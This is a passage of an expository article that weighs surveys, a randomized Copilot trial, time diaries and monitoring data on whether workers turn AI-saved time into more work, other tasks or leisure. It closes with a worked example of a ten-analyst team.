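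These are differences between groups, and they don't mean that a self-employed person who saves 10 per cent of their time produces 10 per cent more. For employees in the reference group, older office workers who used AI lightly, the estimate was about −0.8 points of output for each point of time saved, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For an otherwise similar self-employed person, it would be about 0.3 points.

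The pattern still makes sense, because extra output pays a self-employed person more reliably than an employee on a fixed salary. Suh and colleagues now give on-the-job leisure as only one of several possible reasons why output hasn't risen. Most people use AI for single tasks while the rest of the process stays the same. If a manager takes three days to approve a report, writing it an hour faster doesn't get it to the client any sooner, and the analyst may have to wait. That wait would look like leisure in a survey that separates working time from idle time, though few people would choose to spend an hour that way.

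Another result counts against the original explanation. Suh and Oh's model predicts that people will take more leisure if their working hours respond little to pay, but in the later analysis, people whose hours respond more to pay got less extra output from the time they saved.

The Bank of Korea researchers also compared industries. Since ChatGPT appeared, productivity has not grown faster in industries where more people use AI, and the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. Workers idling away the saved time could explain this, but so could savings too small to detect among everything else that affects an industry's productivity.

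The Bank of Korea researchers' estimate that AI could raise productivity by 1.0 per cent is an upper limit, because it assumes that workers put all the saved time into production. Oh warned of this in Asia Business Daily's coverage of the first results in 2025. The newspaper's later article *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* reported that South Korea's economy could have grown by 4.9 per cent instead of 3.9, but the researchers meant that AI might account for up to one percentage point of the actual 3.9 per cent growth.

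### How both surveys could be right

A worker can move to other tasks and still show no increase in output. The Korean survey covered the volume of work on a list of standard tasks for each occupation. If an analyst spends the saved hour helping a new colleague or reading about a client's business, a Danish survey would count that as other tasks, while the Korean survey might show no extra output. The Korean survey might also show none if the analyst uses the hour to check figures more carefully, because a better report still counts as one report.

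The surveys also covered different workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey chose occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, while Suh and Oh's Korean survey included factory workers, cleaners and farmers. The difference in workers probably explains less than it seems to, because the Korean time savings were largest among professionals and office workers, who resemble the Danish sample.

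Suh and Oh suggest that many employees have a fixed amount of work to get through, so they have no reason to produce more, but the study didn't ask people whether they had such quotas. The differences between Danish occupations fit the idea only partly. Customer support staff, who can usually take another call, were among the most likely to do more of the same task, and teachers were the least likely. But teachers expected to spend the saved time on other parts of the job and were no more likely than average to expect leisure, so people can have a fixed amount of one task and still have other work to do.

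People may also be reluctant to admit that they idle. The Danish survey, a questionnaire from the national statistics office, asked them directly whether they would take more breaks if AI saved them time. The answers were confidential, but "I take longer breaks" is awkward to tell an official body. Suh and Oh worked out idle time from people's answers about their hours, which is less embarrassing. But this relies on people knowing how much of the day they spend idle, and a change of 1.3 percentage points is only about six minutes a day.

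If Korean users stayed at work for 40 hours, about 38 per cent of the time they saved became on-the-job leisure. In Denmark, at most 13 per cent of users expected to take breaks or leisure. To account for 38 per cent of the saved hours, each of them would have to save about four times as much time as other users and take all of it off. The differences in savings between Danish occupations are far too small for that. Either the Danish workers took more breaks than they expected or admitted, or Koreans take more of the saved time as leisure.

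Both surveys also describe fairly small time savings from the tools of 2024 and early 2025. A person who gains an hour a week can easily fill it with tasks that were already waiting, but someone who gains eight hours will finish those tasks sooner, and it is harder to predict from either survey what they would do next.

Neither survey covered chores at home, where no employer expects people to fill the time they save. Augmented Returns found that households using ChatGPT shifted towards leisure, although it measured only their time online. That is the direction we would expect if Danish workers choose other tasks largely because they are at work.

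## What experiments and time records show

Surveys depend on people remembering their hours and reporting their breaks honestly. Software logs and time diaries avoid some of these problems, but their results seem to conflict. In a large randomized trial, people with an AI assistant did slightly less work outside regular hours, but time diaries and monitoring software link AI to longer working days.

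### A random trial in office software

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a trial with 66 large firms, each of which recruited staff to take part. A random draw decided which of the 7,137 workers would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. Busy people were therefore no more likely than others to get it. Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, followed both groups for up to six months using data that the workers' software recorded automatically.

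Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues found that people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on it, a cut of about 17 per cent. In the May version, workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before and at about the same speed. The speed elasticity of email was therefore close to zero, and so was the absorption share if we count only email.

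By contrast, workers spent as long in meetings as before, even though they used Copilot there more than anywhere else, mainly for transcripts and summaries. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. If meetings became more useful, people may have wanted more of them, which would have used up any time saved. Or people may have been unable to shorten meetings without their colleagues' agreement. The researchers favour the second explanation, because time in recurring meetings didn't change either and the typical worker had only one close colleague with the tool. The number of documents people completed also hardly changed. Overall, the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

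Users also worked about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a week less outside their regular hours. If they really saved two hours on email, and didn't do more evening work away from these programs, they gained at least 18 per cent of the saving as free time. The other 98 minutes fell within the regular working day and could have gone to other work or to breaks, so the absorption share for paid work could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82.

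### Why the saving shrank from 3.6 hours to two

In May 2025 the reported saving from the same experiment was 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent. The figures differ mainly because Dillon and colleagues changed who counted as a user.

Both versions first compare everyone offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. By this measure, the offer cut email time by 1.3 hours a week in the May version. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* gives 1.4 hours, or 12 per cent, for the revised paper. The researchers then calculate the saving per user by dividing this average by how much the offer raised the share of people using Copilot.

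In May, a user was someone who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The published figures imply that offering Copilot raised the share of users by about 36 percentage points. Every 100 workers offered the tool saved a total of 129 hours a week, which comes to 3.6 hours each when divided among 36 users. But the median worker with access used Copilot in 39 per cent of weeks and so didn't count as a user. Any time that worker saved was credited to the users.

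In the later version, roughly 80 per cent of workers with access used the tool in the second half of the trial. Its figures imply that access raised the share of users by only about 70 percentage points, probably because some workers in the comparison group also obtained Copilot. Dividing 140 hours among 70 people gives two hours each. This is a better estimate for a typical user, though frequent users may well have saved more.

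### What the software can't see

Telemetry covers only what people do in the programs that produce it. Microsoft's records leave out phone calls, corridor conversations, reading on paper and work in other companies' software. They also don't cover the content of the work, so they can't show whether a report got better. Above all, they don't give total working hours.

In the May paper, regular users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes during the regular working day with no email activity. The extra time did not necessarily go to harder work, because an analyst would have the same record whether they spent the block on a difficult report or at the gym.

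The way the software times email could also exaggerate the saving. A session starts when someone opens a message and continues as long as they open another within 15 minutes. A worker who checks the inbox for two minutes every twelve minutes, ten times in a row, spends 20 minutes on email, but the software records 110. If Copilot helps them deal with the same messages in one 20-minute sitting, the software records a 90-minute saving even though they spend just as long on email. Fewer interruptions are valuable, but they don't give the worker any more time for other things.

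Some of this probably happened, since Dillon and colleagues found that users grouped their email into fewer sessions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, shows how much the result depends on what is timed. When the researchers timed only reading email, Copilot users saved about half an hour a week. That figure probably understates the time saved on all email work, because it leaves out writing replies.

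The trial also can't show what happens when a whole firm uses AI, because few people had the tool at the time. One worker who writes emails faster barely affects colleagues, but if everyone does, each of them may receive more messages and lose some of the time they saved. Dillon and colleagues found no sign that Copilot users harmed their coworkers, but even in the half of the sample whose close coworkers had more access, only 37 per cent of those coworkers had Copilot on average.

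### American diaries before and after ChatGPT

Time diaries include work that leaves no trace in office software, as well as everything people do outside work. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed single-day diaries from 124,385 people in the American Time Use Survey between 2004 and 2023. They excluded the technology industry to study workers who use AI rather than those who build it.

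The survey doesn't ask whether people use AI, so Jiang and colleagues used respondents' occupations instead. For the period around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they took a ranking of occupations from earlier research, in which a language model had judged from job descriptions which tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT. They then compared diaries from 2022 and 2023 to see whether working hours changed more in the highly ranked occupations. They adjusted for age, education, family and other personal characteristics, and changes affecting a whole industry or state.

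For each step up the ranking, which runs from 1 to 100, weekly work rose by 0.075 hours relative to lower-ranked occupations. A move of 50 steps, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, goes with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. These changes are large, since the average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours.

The increase appeared only in occupations where people normally worked less than 45 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI pushes people with manageable schedules closer to their limits. The estimated increase was also about twice as large in jobs that AI complements most, but the difference was not statistically significant.

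They built a second measure to cover the full twenty years. A GPT model compared about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents with the tasks of some 950 occupations and scored each pair from 1 to 10. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its scores for patents from the previous five years, so it can change over time. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure went with 2.25 more hours of work a week across occupations, but only 1.15 more within the same occupation from year to year. Most of the lost leisure was time away from screens, such as socialising and relaxing.

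The long series is weaker evidence about chatbots than its length suggests, because the patents include such things as Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell that lets people talk to visitors. Jobs that resemble such patents probably changed in many ways as offices adopted computers and phones, and any of those changes could have lengthened working hours.

### Why competition might lengthen the day

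The extra hours were greatest where a few employers dominated hiring for an occupation in the region, which left workers with little bargaining power, and where firms competed hard for customers. Jiang and colleagues call both kinds of market competitive, the first because workers compete for a small number of employers.

Their explanation relies on a weak income effect. A worker with no other job options can't insist on a raise when AI makes them more productive, and a firm with many rivals may have to pass the gain on to customers as lower prices. If pay hardly rises, workers have little reason to cut their hours.

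Jiang and colleagues suggest that hours rise partly because AI makes each hour of work more valuable, and they find higher wages in the occupations that AI complements. They also think AI makes it easier for employers to monitor effort. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in remote-capable jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

AI could plausibly lengthen the working day this way, and the pattern across markets fits. But bargaining power and competition also affect how hours respond to inflation, a labour shortage or an order to return to the office, so the pattern doesn't show that AI caused it.

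### Is an extra 3.75 hours plausible?

Too few people used AI in 2023 for its direct effects to explain the result easily. In 2024, Bick and Blandin found that 23 per cent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9 per cent used it every working day. If 23 per cent of workers in the more exposed occupation used it, nobody in the less exposed one did, and all the extra hours came from users, each user would have to work about 16 more hours a week. Even if the gap in use were 50 percentage points, each would have to work seven and a half more hours.

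The effect is also far larger than the time AI saved. The reported saving of 1.4 per cent of all working hours is about half an hour in a 35.2-hour week. To work 3.75 hours more than before, people would have to put back that half-hour and add another 3.75 hours, an absorption share of between 8 and 9. If workers in exposed jobs saved three times the average, the share would still be about 3.5. The share for laundry was only slightly above 1, even though housewives did far more of it once they had machines.

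AI could lead people to work longer even if they don't use it, perhaps because they fear for their jobs or their managers expect more. Those extra hours wouldn't be saved time that people had reinvested, so they would be weak evidence of what people do with time that AI frees.

The comparison measures how the gap in hours between occupations changed, so the estimate can be positive even if hours didn't rise in the exposed ones. Suppose an exposed office job went from 36 hours to 37 while a less exposed warehouse job fell from 36 to 33.25. The estimate would be 3.75 hours, but 2.75 of those would come from the fall in warehouse hours. With one year on each side of ChatGPT's release, the comparison also can't show whether the gap was already widening.

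Remote work is another possible cause. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done at home, and the controls in the main comparison don't separate changes in remote work from changes due to AI. Pabilonia and Vernon found that remote workers' paid hours had almost caught up with everyone else's by 2023–24, so a change in who worked from home, or how they worked, might produce some of the same pattern.

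Danish pay records also cast doubt on a rise of more than 10 per cent, because they ruled out average effects on hours above 2 per cent. Diaries from 2025 would be a better test, because many more people were using AI by then. If AI caused the rise in 2023, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations should have kept growing.

### Developers who wrote more code

Neither the trial nor the diaries show what people do during the working day with the time they save, but software developers leave more detailed records. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* describes a study of 187,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Frank Nagle of MIT and four co-authors followed them from a year before the launch of GitHub Copilot in June 2022 until two years after it. GitHub Copilot, a separate product from the office assistant, at the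 time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. GitHub gave it free to developers on highly ranked open-source projects, so the researchers could compare them with developers who didn't get free access.

| Activity | Share before | Change with Copilot | Implied share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 44% | +12.4% | 49% |
| Project management | 37% | −24.9% | 28% |

Project management here includes reviewing other people's code and looking through requests for help. Developers with Copilot also collaborated nearly 80 per cent less with their peers. Nagle thinks Copilot let them do more of what they wanted to do and less of what they had to. The extra share of coding levelled off over time but did not disappear.

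Shares of activity can't show whether developers' total time on GitHub stayed the same. If it did, they spent more time coding, the activity that AI had made faster, which would put the absorption share for coding above 1. Suppose a developer used to spend 20 hours a week on the site, 8.8 of them coding. Coding would rise to 9.9 hours if the total stayed at 20, but fall to 8.4 hours if the total dropped to 17, even though coding's share would go up in both cases. The records also leave out work that developers do elsewhere, including any paid job that doesn't use the site.

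The developers changed their mix of tasks while the office workers in Microsoft's trial did not, possibly because open-source contributors have more say over what they work on. A project manager in a firm usually can't drop a weekly meeting just because coding has become more enjoyable.

### The headline about 90 extra minutes

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that AI users work up to 90 minutes a day longer than other people. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, published the figure in late October in *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. According to *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026), ActivTrak analysed the computer activity of over 9,100 employees at more than 450 companies between April and September. The average working day was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and 8.4 to 9.1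 hours for heavy users, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes.

Gabriela Mauch, who leads research at ActivTrak, said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". The comparison doesn't support that claim, because people with more work have more reason to try a tool that might speed it up. People who spend longer at a computer also have more chances to open a chatbot. Heavy users may disproportionately be analysts and managers, who would probably work longer hours than receptionists even without AI.

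It is also unclear how much of the longer day is work. Wilkins describes the figures as active time, whereas Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) refers to "workday spans". If a span runs from the first activity to the last, someone who leaves at three to collect a child and answers one email at eight has the five hours in between counted as part of the workday.

In ActivTrak's 2025 report, which covered 218,900 employees, AI users' days were only 8 minutes longer than non-users'. The later figure is for heavy users and this one is for all users, so comparing them doesn't show that the effect of AI grew tenfold. The comparison group may have changed too. When 58 per cent of employees used AI, non-users were a large and varied group. By the 2026 report, 80 per cent used it, and many of the rest may have had part-time jobs or jobs with little computer work.

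The overall trend also conflicts with the headline. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Drives Workload Surge, Eroding Focus Time* reports that the share of employees using AI rose by about half from 2024 to reach 80 per cent, while the average working day became 2 per cent shorter. If AI added 48 minutes to each new user's day, the average should have risen by about 13 minutes, but it fell by roughly 10. Something else may have shortened the day, and AI might lengthen light users' days less than heavy users', but a large effect should be hard to miss when most employees use AI. IT Brief also reports that the share of overutilised employees fell from 12 to 7 per cent and that AI users had more days of healthy utilisation than non-users.

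### Following the same people before and after

Comparing people with themselves is a better way to deal with selection. ActivTrak measured the activity of 10,584 users at 376 companies for 180 days before and after they started using AI. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* reports that time rose by 104 per cent in email, 145 per cent in chat and messaging, and 94 per cent in business management tools. Fortune (2026) notes that time didn't fall in any category, and quotes the company as calling the data "unambiguous".

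Comparing the same people before and after they adopt AI removes lasting differences between them, such as a habit of working late, but not changes that happen around the time of adoption. Someone who gets promoted or joins a demanding project may start using AI and send more email for the same reason. A new employee may have had little to do in the first few weeks, before adopting AI. A comparison group of similar people who hadn't yet adopted AI could show how much activity would have risen without it.

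The increases are too large for an ordinary working day. The smallest was 27 per cent, so someone who used to spend six hours a day in these programs would now spend at least seven hours and 37 minutes in them. Someone who spent two hours on email would now spend more than four. These increases are hard to reconcile with a shorter average working day. Perhaps the software recorded more of people's activity in the later period, or many of them started from very low levels.

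In the randomised trial, by contrast, email fell by 12 per cent among people offered the tool. The trial is much stronger evidence of how AI affects an individual user. But ActivTrak's data are more recent and come from companies where AI is common, so some of the increase in email could be messages that colleagues now write faster. A trial that gave AI to whole firms at random could test this explanation.

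ActivTrak's data on concentration are a little more informative, because they include non-users. Daily focus time fell by 9 per cent, or 23 minutes, among AI users and hardly changed among other employees. This could mean AI users switch more often between a chatbot and their other programs, but it doesn't show that they work longer.

### How the designs compare

None of these studies combines random access to AI with a full count of working hours.

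| Study | Design | Period | Change in hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Random access to an office assistant, with telemetry | 2023–24 | Down 0.36 a week outside regular hours; total unknown | Covers only Microsoft programs, and few colleagues had the tool |
| Jiang and colleagues, around ChatGPT | Diaries from more and less exposed occupations | 2022–23 | Up 3.75 a week | One year on each side, and no record of who used AI |
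| Jiang and colleagues, long series | Diaries matched with AI patents | 2004–23 | Up 1.15 to 2.25 a week | Exposure also reflects older office technology |
| Nagle and co-authors, reported by Eastwood | Developers with and without free access to a coding tool | 2021–24 | Unknown; larger share spent coding | Measures shares of activity on one website |
| ActivTrak, users and non-users | Monitoring software at over 450 companies | April–September 2026 | Up 0.8 to 1.5 a day among heavy users | Busy people may be more likely to use AI |
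| ActivTrak, before and after | The same people for 180 days on each side of adoption | 2026 report | Up in every type of program; total unclear | No comparison group for time in programs |

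## Who decides what happens to a saved hour at work

Records of working hours don't show who chose what happened to the saved time. A commuter can decide alone how to use six saved minutes, but an analyst who finishes a report early has a manager who may want another one and colleagues who would have to read it.

### Workers who give themselves more to do

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Harvard Business Review published their early results, and the American Association for Physician Leadership also published them as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers, product managers and others. Ye told Laura Counts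 in an interview for the university that one question was what people now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before AI.

The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People would once have put off or outsourced some of this work, and some of it might have justified hiring another person.

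When product managers wrote code that engineers used to write, the engineers spent some of the time this should have saved them correcting colleagues' AI-written code and finishing changes that others had left half done. They also coached people who were "vibe-coding" (describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code). Much of this help happened in chat threads or at someone's desk, so it probably wouldn't appear in a company's project records.

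People also worked during what used to be breaks. They sent prompts at lunch or while a file loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving so that the AI could work while they were away. This rarely felt like extra work, so someone who spends half of lunch prompting an AI tool may still report a full lunch break in a survey.

Workers sped up without being ordered to. According to Ranganathan and Ye, expectations rose because workers could see how much their colleagues were getting done. Ye told Counts that what began as extra effort could become the standard. When one person voluntarily does more, it can therefore become harder for colleagues to go home early.

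The study is good evidence of how this happens but weak evidence of how often it does. It covers one firm, in an industry where people tend to like new tools, and has no comparison group without AI. The researchers didn't measure total hours, so we can't calculate an absorption share. Some of the extra work was experimentation, which may fade as the tools become familiar. In the Danish survey, only 17 per cent of chatbot users said the tools had increased their workload. A receptionist or a teacher also has fewer chances than a product manager to take over an engineer's tasks.

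### What managers expect, and what they say about their own hours

CIO Dive reports on a survey of 2,000 workers by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new tools. More than half said that because of AI, their manager or team now wanted them to get more done without extra hours. In Business Phoenix's *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations* describes a survey by the careers site ResumeTemplates in which 45 per cent of workers said that managers mention AI when they hand out extra work, and only 16 per cent said their workload had fallen.

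Managers may be citing AI as the reason for work they would have assigned anyway. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist at ResumeTemplates, points out that years of layoffs have left many teams smaller. If a colleague leaves and the manager says AI will help the team cover, those who remain have extra work because the post is empty.

The Star's *Bosses want to use AI to boost productivity* (2024) describes similar pressure in an earlier survey by Upwork, a freelancing platform, in which 21 per cent of workers said their employer had asked them to do more as a direct result of AI. Upwork and WalkMe asked different people different questions, so the difference between 21 per cent and WalkMe's figure of more than half shouldn't be read as a trend.

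Senior managers are more positive about AI's effect on their own working time. Ingham (2026), in *AI has cut daily working time*, reports on a survey of 1,701 leaders in seven countries, which the research company Nielsen ran for monday.com, a seller of work-management software. In Britain, 43 per cent of directors and senior managers said AI had reduced their daily working time, compared with 40 per cent in the United States and 29 per cent in France.

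These managers are unusual, since 94 per cent of the British respondents said their firm had asked them to lead an AI pilot, and people in charge of a pilot have some reason to think it is going well. Even so, 44 per cent of the British group said they spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55 per cent said that finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved.

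The two accounts could both be true. A director who finishes the day's email by four o'clock can often leave, but a junior analyst can't. In the same survey, 83 per cent of the British managers said that speed of output had become more important when they evaluated employees. An analyst who writes the usual ten reports and goes home early might get a worse appraisal than a colleague who stays and writes twelve. Ben Barnett of monday.com assumed that the decision belongs to employers when he told Ingham that "employers must think carefully about how the working day is used".

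Some employers set targets for AI use. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that required a minimum amount of AI use and later lowered it, branch by branch. Use then fell and the mix of uses changed, so at least some of the earlier use depended on the target. Prompts typed only to meet a quota take up time without saving any.

### Cutting posts instead of raising targets

Few employers seem to have used saved hours to employ fewer people so far. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) surveyed corporate executives and found that AI had not led firms to reduce their headcount and that they did not plan to do so in the near future. Large companies were the exception and expected AI to cut their employment by 0.8 per cent in 2026.

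The 0.8 per cent job cut that executives forecast is small, but so is the reported time saving. American workers said in mid-2026 that AI saved about 2.2 per cent of all working hours. If large companies save about as much as everyone else, the job cut would account for more than a third of the saving. But it is a forecast, and a firm may cut jobs because it expects AI to save time later.

The Richmond Fed also found that the productivity gains executives credited to AI were larger than the gains implied by their firms' revenue per worker. Executives may overestimate what AI does. But we would also expect this gap if much of the saved time goes into work that customers don't pay for, such as longer documents and extra internal analysis.

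### When extra output lands on someone else

Scientists choose their own tasks more freely than most employees, so they are a useful comparison with travellers. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, but this covers only people who saved time overall, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They were about three quarters of the sample, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), so the average for all the scientists would be about five hours if the rest neither gained nor lost time.

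Five hours is still more than twice what typical American AI users report. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Scientists put most of the saved time back into research. DeepTech gives nearly 30 per cent for producing more research, about 20 per cent for experiments and data collection, and about 20 per cent for harder problems. If these are shares of the saved hours, the absorption share for research is at least about 0.7. No manager had to demand this, though scientists' careers depend so heavily on results that they may not feel they have much choice.

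Checking the AI's output also takes up a good part of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A quarter of a seven-hour saving is an hour and 45 minutes.

The extra ideas then have to wait for laboratory testing. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41 per cent of scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while 25 per cent had a smaller one. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. DeepTech illustrates the problem with a group that used to have ten promising ideas a month and could test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the number of tests to only ten, 90 ideas remain untested.

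AI could also explain some of the shrinking backlogs. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that researchers in computational fields can go from idea to result without leaving the computer. A mathematician or programmer may get through ideas faster than new ones arrive, while a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

Scientific papers also take up other people's time. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how AI tools relate to scientists' output in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). AI may not have caused the whole difference, because large and productive groups may have adopted it first.

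Suppose a scientist goes from two papers a year to six, and each paper needs two referees. The scientist's papers then require twelve referee reports a year instead of four. Unless the scientist also agrees to referee more, the eight additional reports are extra work for colleagues, who may not have saved any time.

Some of the extra work in offices is fixing what colleagues produced with AI. Founder Reports surveyed more than 2,000 American workers for *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* and found that 57 per cent of managers had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38 per cent of non-managers. Managers see more people's work, so they have more chances to find bad work, and these figures don't show how long the repairs took.

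The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a study by Workday, a business software company, in which rework used up nearly 40 per cent of the time that AI saved. At that rate, someone who saves five hours spends nearly two of them on corrections. But Workday surveyed business leaders, who may not know how their staff spend their time.

Job applications could absorb time without benefiting anyone. If AI lets every applicant apply for twice as many jobs, recruiters have twice as many applications to read, but the number of vacancies hasn't changed, so each applicant's chance of getting a job is about the same as before. But an applicant who sends fewer than everyone else will fall behind, so nobody wants to cut back alone.

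### How far the comparison with traffic goes

If AI speeds up writing and analysis but laboratories, referees and managers work at their old speed, more work can end up waiting for them. Measuring only the time saved on writing and analysis would then overstate how much sooner projects finish.

But a traffic jam limits itself, because drivers have to sit in the queue they join. An applicant or author may wait longer for a reply, but can do other things while the recruiter or referee does the reading, so the delay is a much weaker reason to send fewer applications or papers.

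An untested hypothesis can wait without taking up anyone's time. A growing backlog means that testing hasn't kept pace with ideas, but the saved hours aren't absorbed until someone sorts through the ideas or runs the experiments. The laboratory can also pick the best ten ideas out of 100, which might lead to better discoveries from the same number of experiments. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

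The evidence for induced traffic is also better, because Duranton and Turner could separate the effect of new roads from other causes of growth. The scientists only reported how their backlogs of untested ideas had changed, and a backlog can grow for reasons other than AI, such as the loss of a technician.

### Keeping the time

Workers can keep saved time most directly when they have a fixed amount to do. Some British refuse crews have worked under "job and finish", which lets them go home once they have emptied all the bins on their round. If they get a faster lorry, they have a shorter day until the council lengthens the round. Office workers rarely have such a clear finishing point, but Suh and Oh think many Korean employees have fixed workloads and use the time they save to make their days easier. They argue that productivity statistics miss this benefit because it doesn't show up as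 output.

Self-employed people can stop work whenever they like, but they may use saved time to do more work instead. In the later Korean analysis, time savings were associated with a larger increase in output among the self-employed than among employees. A freelancer who finishes early can earn more by taking another job, and may worry about having no work next month.

Collective agreements can help because they bind everyone at once. In the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, an engineer who cut back would have looked slow beside colleagues who didn't. If a union and an employer agree on a 38-hour week, nobody falls behind by going home. But shorter hours may mean lower pay. In 2018 the German union IG Metall won metalworkers the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, but their pay fell with their hours. Bargaining power matters too, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding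 that hours rose most where workers had few other employers to choose from.

A four-day week at full pay is a much larger step. It cuts hours by a fifth, so workers need to produce 25 per cent more per hour to keep output the same. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers tried shorter hours for six months without cutting pay, and 56 of the organisations chose to continue. The trial was nearly over when ChatGPT came out, so they evidently saved time by means other than generative AI.

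All of those firms had volunteered. Firms that expect serious disruption on Fridays don't sign up, while those with many pointless meetings can easily make up the lost hours by cutting them. The success rate among volunteers is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at an average firm.

The same problem would make it hard to judge a firm's claim that AI made its four-day week possible. The firm might have managed the shorter week without AI, or AI might have helped only because the managers already wanted shorter hours. A better trial would randomly assign each firm an AI tool, a shorter week, both or neither, after recruiting only firms willing to accept any of the four. That would show whether AI makes it easier to maintain output in fewer hours, though still only among firms willing to try.

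### A team of ten

Suppose ten analysts each work 40 hours a week and together write 100 reports, at four hours per report. An AI tool cuts the time for each report by 5 per cent. The 100 reports now take 380 hours instead of 400, so the team saves 20 hours a week, which is two hours each or half of one person's week.

| What happens next | Reports a week | Hours on tasks | People and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
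| Before AI | 100 | 400 | 10 people, 40 hours each |
| The manager raises the target | 105 | 400 | 10 people, 40 hours each |
| The analysts take on other tasks | 100 | 400, of which 20 on new tasks | 10 people, 40 hours each |
| The analysts take longer breaks | 100 | 380 | 10 people, 40 paid hours each |
| An agreement shortens the week | 100 | 380 | 10 people, 38 hours each |
| One post becomes half-time | 100 | 380 | 9 people at 40 hours, 1 at 20 |
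| One analyst leaves and the target stays | 100 | 380 | 9 people, about 42 hours each |
| The team moves to a four-day week | 84 | 320 | 10 people, 32 hours each |

If the manager raises the target, the team may spend all of its saved time on reports without the client getting any more of them. Suppose the manager spends 20 minutes checking each report, which takes a little over 33 hours a week. Five more reports need another hour and 40 minutes. If the manager can't find that time, the backlog of unchecked reports grows by five a week and reaches 50 after ten weeks.

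A four-day week would reduce the team's output by 16 reports a week. The tool would prevent this only if it cut the time per report by 20 per cent, four times as much as it does now.

If one of ten analysts leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement, the team loses 40 hours of work a week, but AI has saved only 20. The other nine have to cover the remaining 20 hours, so each works about two hours and 13 minutes longer a week. If they are on salaries with no overtime pay, the firm stops paying for 40 hours of work and the analysts do 20 of those hours unpaid. A survey of the nine would find that they work longer than before they started using AI, although the tool has made every report quicker to write.
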